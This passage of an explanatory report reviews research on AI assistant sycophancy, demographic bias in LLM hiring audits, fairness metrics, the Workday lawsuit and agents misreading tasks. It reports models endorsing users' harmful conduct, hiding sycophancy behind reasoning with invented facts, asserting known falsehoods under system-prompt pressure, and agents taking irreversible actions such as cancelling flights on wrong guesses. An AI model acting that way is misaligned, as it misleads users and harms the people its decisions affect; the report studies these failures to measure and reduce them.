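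The models endorsed the user's conduct in 51% of the forum cases and 47% of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues write that, across the study, AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". Press accounts differ on whether this means 49 percentage points or a relative increase of 49%. The paper's main chart suggests percentage points. For general advice, it labels each model's bar with the difference from a human rate of 39%, and the average difference is 48. It does the same for the forum posts, where a relative increase can't be calculated because the human rate is 0%. So on general advice, people endorsed the user about 39% of the time and the models about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 48% would have put the models at only 58%.

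These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. For the median model, only 885 replies to the general requests and 1,432 replies to the harmful statements counted. Clear endorsements of harmful acts therefore made up roughly a tenth of all replies to those statements, compared with nearly half of the replies that counted. The human rate of 0% on the forum posts also results from how the researchers selected the posts, although the results held up when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead.

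Rates in ordinary use look lower. Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance and, according to Ye and colleagues, found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Pushback may cause some of that difference, but conversations in which users push back probably differ in other ways too.

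### What it does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

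People who received endorsement felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and by 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read an endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism.

Even so, participants rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9–15% higher. In the first experiment and the live chats, they also reported 6–9% more trust in the model and were 13% more willing to return to it. Cheng and colleagues argue that this leaves developers with little commercial reason to remove sycophancy.

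Two obvious safeguards did not detectably change sycophancy's effect on people's judgement. Replies in a neutral, machine-like style influenced participants as much as warm ones. Participants who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

The experiments included no neutral reply, so they cannot separate the harm done by endorsement from the good done by criticism. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel justified. The study also measured intentions straight after a single interaction, so it does not show whether people later behaved differently.

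Different forms of sycophancy probably have different effects. In experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, which Ye and colleagues summarise, validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts made their opinions more extreme. A test that measures only flattery could miss the form that affects people's opinions.

### What reduces it

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction. Pokharel and Agrawal told their models to put accuracy before agreement and to keep answers they believed were correct. On the two sets of questions, true sycophancy fell by 13 and 26 percentage points in Qwen and by 16 and 14 in GPT-5.4 mini. Llama's rate hardly changed, rising 4 points on one set and falling 4 on the other. Telling the models to treat the question as if it concerned a third party was less reliable and raised Llama's rate on Global MMLU by 14 points.

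Asking a model to reason step by step before answering lowered the rate by 22 to 33 points in the two open models and by 13 to 15 in GPT-5.4 mini. Asking it to translate the question into English and reason in English usually worked slightly better. Pokharel and Agrawal conclude that reasoning works better than instructions. Their results support this for the open models, but in GPT-5.4 mini the plain instruction did slightly better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

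In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in models' reasoning. They gave six models about 3,100 factual questions and a similar number of questions without a right answer. They added a hint, either the user's guess or a suggestion from a Stanford professor. The hints on the factual questions were always wrong. Without reasoning, Qwen 2.5 followed the professor on 84% of the questions it had answered correctly with no hint. With reasoning, this fell to 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its rate rose from 16% to 25%.

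Reasoning can also hide the sycophancy that remains. When the open models still gave the hinted answer to a factual question, their reasoning often supported a different answer, or none, before ending with the hinted one. Less often, it reached the hinted answer through an invented fact or a faulty calculation. On questions without a right answer, the reasoning typically gave only the arguments for the hinted side. Its length, sentence structure and tone barely differed from those of reasoning produced without a hint. A user who reads such an argument may trust a wrong answer more than if the model had stated it without reasoning. Testers have to compare the answers given with and without the hint, because the reasoning may look normal.

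Developers can also retrain the model. Anthropic used artificially generated training examples to roughly halve sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in conversations about relationships. According to Ye and colleagues, the improvement carried over to other topics.

For false claims inside routine tasks, Chen and colleagues tried changing the model's internal state while it wrote. They took pairs of prompts in which the model corrected a claim when it stood alone but complied inside a task, and averaged the difference between the two internal states. At one of the middle layers of processing, they then added a multiple of this difference:

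new state = old state + α × direction of correction

The number α sets the strength of the push. With the push, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 58% of cases in a set where it had previously corrected none. The method requires access to the model's internals, so users of commercial assistants cannot apply it themselves. It also reduced reasoning ability in at least one of the two models tested. A second method from the same team avoided this reduction.

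Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, particularly when users expressed vulnerability. Developers may therefore struggle to reduce sycophancy without losing some of the warmth that users value and that distressed people need.

### Do stronger models give way less?

Stronger models generally resist simple false hints better. In tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong guess 32% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 24% with it. For o3-mini, a later reasoning model, the rates were 5% and 1%. Both models are now old, but newer comparisons show the same pattern. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which examines the chat interface that ordinary users see, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o.

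That study also found large differences between the chat interface and the programming interface that researchers usually use for automated tests, so a low score in an automated test may be weak evidence of how the product people use behaves. Conversations with nearly the same average level of a behaviour also developed very differently from turn to turn, so an average can hide a conversation that steadily gets worse.

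More capable models can still be vulnerable to some kinds of pressure, as the open-model results from Blank's team suggested. Even with reasoning, o3-mini dropped a correct answer 12% of the time when the hint came from a professor. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of false premises when they stood alone, but did worst of the eight models when the same premises appeared in routine tasks.

Results for the newer Claude models are mixed. Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. The pressure came from system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users arrive. Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the falsehood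 fairly harmless. This doesn't show that the model flatters people more, because it was deferring to the business rather than the user.

### When a model should change its mind

A model could get a perfect score on many of these tests by never changing an answer, but it would then also ignore users who were right. Pokharel and Agrawal found that when a model was wrong at first and changed its answer under pressure, the new answer was correct 40–45% of the time.

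In their experiment, GPT-5.4 mini would still have scored higher if it had never changed its answers. It answered 77% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly when asked neutrally. Under pressure, it lost about 16 points by abandoning right answers and gained about 6 by replacing wrong ones, ending at roughly 67%. But the researchers objected to every answer, so their objections carried no information about whether it was right. Real users often object because they know something; the manager, for example, may have Farida's reference on her desk.

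A better standard would allow for how much an objection tells the model. Katherine Atwell and colleagues, whose 2025 definition Ye and colleagues describe, count a response as sycophantic to the extent that the model moves further towards the user's view than a rational reasoner would after seeing the same evidence. Bayes' rule gives the rational amount of movement:

odds that the answer is right after an objection = odds before × (chance of an objection if right / chance of an objection if wrong)

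Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones. An objection lowers the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%, so the model should keep its answer but express more doubt. If it had been only 60% sure, the objection would lower its confidence to 33%, and it should reconsider. It is hard to know how informative an objection is. A manager's objections probably deserve more weight on payroll than on antibiotics.

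Developers can also overcorrect for sycophancy. Anthropic's favorable report on Sonnet 5 included a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which err in the opposite direction. To detect overcorrection, testers need to include cases where the user correctly disagrees with the model, and check that the model changes its answer.

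## Bias: when outputs depend on what should not matter

When a model is sycophantic, its answer depends on what the user thinks. Answers can also depend on things that nobody would offer as a reason, such as an applicant's name or the order of files in a folder. People use "bias" for all such shifts, but they include several problems that need different tests.

For statisticians, bias is error that does not average out:

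bias = average estimate − average true value

Suppose the assistant estimates how long each applicant has worked in payroll and counts unpaid placements as jobs. It might then credit everyone with an extra year. The ranking would stay the same, but people with two years' experience would pass a three-year minimum.

An assistant treats groups unequally when its result changes with race, sex, age or a similar characteristic that should not affect it, as when it leaves Farida off a shortlist she would have made under the name Frances. It can do this without any statistical bias. If it adds a year to every man's experience and subtracts a year from every woman's, its errors average out to zero in a pool with as many women as men.

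Other biases come from how a question is presented rather than from demographic groups. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine open models pairs of résumés with the same qualifications. When the models had to choose one, they overwhelmingly chose whichever came first. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), asking models to explain their decision made them 15–40% less likely to hire the applicant.

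Biases like these can be mistaken for discrimination. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties, the models appeared to select minority applicants at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. Testers can cancel out the effect of order by running each comparison twice with the positions swapped, but they also need to let the model answer "equally good".

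### Where group bias comes from

Training data sometimes include too few examples of some groups. If 95% of the training résumés list American qualifications, a model can misjudge every foreign certificate and still be right 95% of the time, so its high overall accuracy can hide the problem. Collecting more résumés with foreign certificates would help.

More data of the same kind will not help if the labels are wrong. A developer training a model to recognise good applicants needs examples, and the easiest to obtain are people whom employers hired in the past. If managers used to reject older applicants, the records mark those applicants as unsuitable, and a model that learns the records perfectly will reject older applicants too. According to the law firm DWT (2025), people suing Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants, claim that its tools rely on biased training data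 or copy earlier discriminatory hiring.

In a general-purpose language model the sources are harder to separate, because the model did not learn whom to hire from a single list of past decisions. Researchers can at least compare a model before and after assistant training. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, did this for ten open models. They created ten vacancies in each of 76 occupations, with two applicants for each vacancy, and changed one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. After assistant training, the models' bias against older applicants grew by 3.6 percentage points on average, and it grew in eight of the ten models. Saved versions of one model, Olmo, suggest that the change came from fine-tuning on example answers. That stage also improved Olmo's ability to choose applicants by their qualifications the most, so a developer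 could not simply skip it.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Builders can also introduce bias by choosing the wrong thing to predict. In a well-known American case, hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find patients for programmes that offer extra care to people with complex illnesses. The programmes were for patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large teaching hospital.

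Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The algorithm therefore predicted costs well, and it did not use race as an input. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care, and the algorithm treated this lower spending as a sign of lower need.

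The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer to train a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

In ISO 21448's terms, this was an insufficiency of specification. The algorithm would have passed verification against the requirement "predict costs accurately", and only validation against the programme's purpose could reveal the problem. Here people chose cost as the stand-in for illness. Models can also learn their own stand-ins during training, which is a separate failure mode.

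### What paired résumés reveal

A tester who cannot see the training data can still check whether a characteristic affects the result. In a paired-résumé audit, two applications differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. Economists developed the method to study employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2004 that fictitious applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In a 2022 study of 108 large American companies, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications and found a gap in callback rates of 2.1 percentage points, or 1.6 within the same employer and occupation.

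Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, which gave 24,024 complete pairs per model. Both members of a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one applicant at a time, in the role of a hiring manager, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The measure was simple:

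race gap = % of White-named applicants called back − % of Black-named applicants called back

Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect this gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, split 1,396 pairs. It called back only the White-named applicant in 953 of them and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 points. If names had no systematic effect, the split pairs would divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even division, where b and c are the two counts:

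test statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo the value is about 186.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B), although the two smallest gaps could be due to chance given the number of models tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4 mini, showed no clear gap.

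The pattern for gender was similar. Gao and colleagues tested 13 of the models on 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by margins ranging from 0.18 points for Gemma 4 31B to 5.80 for Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap.

Names can affect individual decisions even when the average gap is near zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers within 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, but that does not help an applicant who loses an interview because of her name. Among the later models, Gemma 4 31B had the fewest split pairs, with 547, so GPT-5.4 mini had at least that many even though its gap was only 0.14 points. Some of the splits may be random, since models' answers can vary slightly even on settings meant to prevent it.

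Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal across model generations, and suggest that assistant training first overcorrected a bias in the original text and later moved towards neutrality. The results fit this explanation, but the older generation consists of a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Gerszberg and colleagues tested several others of similar age, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and an early Mistral model. Across their whole set, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. GPT-3.5-turbo may therefore have been unusual for its time in how it treated gender.

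The comparison by Bone and colleagues also only weakly supports the explanation. Assistant training moved their ten models towards Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 points on average, but a few models accounted for most of the shift. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the shift on race was close to zero.

### More interviews, lower salaries

Bias can also change direction depending on the question. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries instead of deciding whom to interview. They gave each of 2,484 anonymised résumés twelve identities, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model read every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training.

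Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates in both roles. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 1.0–2.8% of the average for the female versions. Differences between races were less consistent.

These versions differed in more than name and pronouns. A female version might describe the applicant as "understanding" and a "people manager", where the male one used "technical" and "technical lead". An employer could reasonably pay more for a technical lead, so part of the gap may not be gender bias. To separate the effect of gender from the effect of the descriptions, the researchers took 300 résumés and combined each set of descriptions with both male and female names, titles and pronouns.

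The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all four models tested, in both roles. When the descriptions stayed the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2–1.5% in three of the four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one model playing the expert. Where this effect was clear, it made up about a third to three-fifths of the whole gap.

The salary results need not contradict the callback audit, because a model can favour women when selecting candidates and still offer them less money. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points in the tests by Gao and colleagues, while a DeepSeek model in the study by Keita and colleagues gave men salaries about 2% higher. Most of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested were more likely to hire women but offered them less money, although the overall pay gap was under three cents in the dollar.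 An employer who audits only the interview stage could conclude that a model favours women and miss the lower offers.

### Why removing names is not enough

Even when names are removed from résumés to prevent bias, models can infer ethnicity and gender from other details. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 résumés written without names for jobs in Singapore. Each had 40 variants, which added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular ethnic groups and genders. The models tested could identify both characteristics with scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone, and gender mainly from activities and hobbies.

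A recruiter could delete the languages as well, but Chen and Xiao found that this would not be enough to hide a candidate's background. They gave all 620 of their résumés the same language entry, English, and varied only the descriptions of community work and interests. On average, models identified the intended background 76% of the time. The models always succeeded when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues, success ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

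The two studies disagree on whether models that can infer someone's background also act on it. Across the 18 models that Tan and colleagues tested, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian male markers tended to rank highest, and those of Malay and Indian women lowest. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on hiring, and any common difference in score between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

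Differences in the countries, models, clues and measures used may explain some of this. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted everybody, so their shortlists could not show a disparity. Tan and colleagues counted which applicants reached the top score for a job, so a difference of one point could decide the outcome. The manager with sixty applicants and five places is closer to the second situation, because small differences near the cut-off matter.

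Instructions are not a dependable substitute for hiding a person's identity from the model. In the study by Tan and colleagues, asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average disparity between groups, although some models improved. Gerszberg and colleagues told models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, but this did not consistently reduce bias. Keita's team found that giving models the role of a fairness-trained expert narrowed the salary gap in some models and widened it in others. Telling the models to base the salary only on the name, although they still saw the whole résumé, widened the gap in eight of ten cases.

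### Different cues, different verdicts

Most audits signal identity with one kind of cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four: names, explicit statements such as "User is a Black male", earlier conversations with people from each group, and, for race only, dialect. The study sent three models 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, legal or salary advice in situations where the user's race and gender should make no difference.

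They measured how much each cue changed a model's answers compared with the same prompt without a cue. The changes were almost identical when the same type of cue signalled Black and White users (a correlation of 0.98), but less similar when different cues signalled the same race (0.66). The answers therefore depended more on the choice of cue than on the race it signalled.

The choice of cue can reverse an audit's conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, one cue indicated an advantage for Black users and another a disadvantage, by more than chance would explain. Cues for gender also conflicted in eight of the nine. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, but this much disagreement makes a single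 cue weak evidence of that direction.

Part of the reason is that models often fail to recognise some cues as signs of race. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 recognised explicit statements 99% of the time but identified users with distinctively Black names as Black only 9–36% of the time, depending on the list of names. Cues also carry information besides race, as when rewriting a question in African American English changes its grammar and reading level. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. It may have been responding to the wording itself. People who write in the dialect get different advice in either case, but if the wording is the cause, the remedy would have to address dialect.

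The reversal that Gao and colleagues reported therefore concerns names, and does not show how the same models would treat an applicant whose cover letter uses African American English. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately, because a pooled average would hide the differences between them.

### When models reject the same people

An applicant whom one biased employer rejects can apply to another, but this helps less if the employers use models that make similar decisions. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of their ten models would choose the other candidate more than half the time. If each model rejected half the applicants independently of the others, about 1% of applicants would be systemically excluded. The actual figure was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% after assistant training.

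Most of the increase arose because the models agreed more after training about who was better qualified, and it had little to do with demographic bias. Some applicants will lose to a stronger candidate whoever decides, but bias affected which applicants were excluded. On average, the trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Across all combinations of age, race and gender, the rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

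The experiment probably overstates how often this would happen to a real applicant, because every model compared the same two people, while a real applicant competes against different people at each company. It also used fairly small open models and brief profiles instead of full résumés. But it shows why testing models one at a time can miss a harm, since a small bias against older workers matters more when nine out of ten employers share it.

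### When fairness measures conflict

In paired audits, testers check whether a cue changes the answer for otherwise identical people. They also compare results across whole groups, where reasonable measures of fairness can conflict.

Suppose that two groups of 100 people each apply for jobs. In Group A, 50 people are qualified, and in Group B, 20 are, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%. In both groups, 80% of the people the assistant shortlists are qualified (its precision), and it shortlists 80% of the qualified people (its detection rate).

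| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Detection rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |

The false-positive rate, the share of unqualified people who get through, is four times as high in Group A as in the other group. This is so even though the assistant selects the same share of qualified people in both groups, and the same share of those it selects are qualified. The other group's selection rate is 0.4 times Group A's, well below the American warning level of 0.8.

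No adjustment can avoid this while precision and detection stay the same. Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in a 2017 paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

false-positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for Group B. If both groups have the same precision and detection rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the system accepts no unqualified people or finds no qualified ones.

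Equalising a different measure would lead to more errors. To give Group B a false-positive rate of 20% with the same detection rate, the assistant would have to shortlist 16 unqualified people alongside the 16 qualified ones, and its precision for that group would fall to 50%. To select 50 people from each group, it would have to shortlist at least 30 unqualified people from Group B. If it instead shortlisted only 20 people from Group A at the same precision, it would miss 34 of that group's 50 qualified applicants.

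In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of White ones. The software's developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

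### Choosing a measure

A tester therefore cannot ask for a system that is fair by every measure, and has to choose one measure and defend that choice. Each measure has supporters.

The case for equal precision is that whoever acts on a result should be able to trust it equally for everyone. If shortlisted members of Group B were less likely to be qualified, managers might learn to discount the whole group. But equal precision is not enough if the target is badly chosen. The algorithm Obermeyer studied met a closely related standard, since patients with equal scores had equal costs whatever their group, but it still directed care away from sicker patients.

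Equal detection compares how often qualified people in each group are chosen. It suits decisions about who gets something valuable, such as an interview or a place in a care programme, because the main harm falls on qualified people whom the system overlooks. It is hard to measure in hiring because employers rarely learn how good the rejected applicants were. When a positive result is harmful, as with a fraud accusation or a high risk score in court, equal false-positive rates are more suitable because the people harmed are those wrongly flagged.

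Supporters of equal selection rates often distrust the labels. If Group B's base rate of 20% reflects biased past assessments or unequal access to training, measures that take it as given will reproduce the inequality. Equal selection rates can also be checked without a record of who was truly qualified. Critics object that an employer could equalize the rates by choosing carefully from one group and at random from the other, and that equal rates require different standards for the two groups if the base rates are accurate.

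A sensible minimum for the hospital's assistant is that its result stays the same when only the name changes. This test avoids the conflict over base rates, and nobody has a good reason to defend a shortlist that fails it. But it cannot be the only test, because a system can ignore race completely and still predict the wrong thing, as the health-cost algorithm did.

For the hospital's shortlist, equal detection seems the best second measure, because the worst mistake would be overlooking a qualified person like Farida. To apply it, the hospital would need people to assess a random sample of all the applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the assistant's ranking. Those assessments could be biased too, so the tester would have to explain why they deserve more trust than the old hiring records.

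### The Workday case

Courts are now considering some of these questions in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, after applying for 80 to 100 positions since 2018, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). The suit alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action on the age claim. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes the bar for this step as low. The ruling let the plaintiffs notify other applicants but did not decide whether anyone had suffered discrimination. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss discrimination claims against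 the company.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability, which it said could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that most of the people who joined have no evidence that its AI scored them. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

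That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A fair comparison would need rejection rates by group, with and without the features. The evidence in the case does not yet allow this for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over contain no ages. The published audits cannot provide this comparison either, because they tested general-purpose language models, not Workday's products.

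Judge Rita Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

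## Misreading the task

An unbiased assistant can still produce the wrong shortlist if it does a different task from the one the manager intended. When it counted any payroll work instead of only hospital payroll work, it may have ranked the applicants competently but by the wrong criterion.

Many misreadings begin with a request that doesn't make clear what the user wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and context leave several courses of action open. "Find people with payroll experience" is underspecified if nothing else shows which kind of payroll experience counts. The same words are clear enough if the folder the assistant is working in also contains a job advert that requires three years of payroll work in a hospital. In that case the assistant should read the advert,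 because asking the user which kind they meant would waste their time.

An agent can also misread a clear request. In an example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent to request $30 from someone, and the agent sends that person $30 instead. A clarifying question would not have helped, because the request was complete. Pursuing a measure of success instead of the task is a different error, and it can also happen however clear the request is.

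### Where requests leave room for error

A request can go wrong in at least five ways:

- A word has several meanings. An instruction to "clear" some notifications could mean archiving them or deleting them.
- A detail is missing. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.
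- Instructions conflict. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, gave agents a booking that had to match the traveller's cabin class and also be in a different one.
- The assistant assumes something false about the setting. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones.
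- The assistant loses the original goal over a long exchange. The manager might say at the start that only hospital payroll counts, and find supermarket clerks on the list two hours later.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on tasks that users either stated in full or revealed over several messages. On average, the models performed 39% worse when the task was revealed gradually. They guessed at missing details early, produced a full answer too soon and then relied on it too heavily.

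Agents that work for hours can also lose track of what the user decided. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent periodically replaces the record of its session with a summary, a step called compaction. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tracked 20 project decisions that a user had mentioned once each, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12. The share that survived was 91% after one summary, 62% after two and 46% after three. When the model lost a decision, it went back to the usual default without warning, so its work looked sensible to anyone who had forgotten the decision.

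According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), which reviews earlier work, summaries drop prohibitions and instructions about how to work far more often than descriptions of what to build. A summary is therefore more likely to lose "don't contact the applicants yet" than "give me five names".

Current models still lose information this way. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents had to finish long tasks from a summary of a run that had originally succeeded. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 68.5%, and the average was 56.7%. Some of these failures probably had other causes, since agents don't succeed every time even with the full record.

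### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Models often give no sign that a request is unclear, even when they can tell that it is. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable answer. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on which film the user means. Most models identified roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when given only the question, the models nearly always answered it. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

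Many assistants search for relevant documents before they answer. When Su and Cardie supplied passages from Wikipedia, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. The researchers suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. A passage about the 1982 film contains an answer, but it doesn't indicate which Annie the user meant.

The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, which explains some of their success at recognising the ambiguous ones. The models were fairly old, with GPT-4.1 among the newest.

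Newer models differ a lot in how often they ask for clarification. Gulati and colleagues tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with incomplete instructions, with a simulated user available to answer questions. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Researchers examining real conversations in the WildChat collection also found that models tend to answer when they should ask for clarification.

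Longer reasoning does not reliably prevent a model from misreading a task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which GPT-5.4 mini asked very few clarifying questions at the higher reasoning settings. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

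### When "finalize" could mean save or send

A wrong guess does more damage when the assistant acts on it. Liu and colleagues built AgentAbstain to test whether agents hold back when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one respect, so that the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

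Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59% of those they should not have. Pairs with ambiguous instructions were harder than most. GLM-5 passed 53% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 passed 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 33%. There were only about 30 of these pairs, so a three-point gap is a difference of one pair.

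In one of these tasks, "finalize" could mean either save or send, and Claude Opus 4.7 saved. In another, "reconcile" could mean reporting a discrepancy or making a purchase to correct it, and GPT-4o treated it as a request for information. In a third, GPT-4o wrote that some articles "can be cleared" but did not clear them. These choices did no harm, but no model pointed out the ambiguity in any of the tasks. Liu and colleagues call this "safety-by-luck" because nothing indicates that the models noticed a riskier reading and avoided it.

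Other guesses had worse results. Gemini 3 Flash picked a cabin class for the contradictory booking and completed it without comment. In another travel task, seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and telling the traveller afterwards could not recover the seat.

The agents were no more careful when a task changed something than when it only produced a report. They correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of those that did not.

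### What missing information does to an agent

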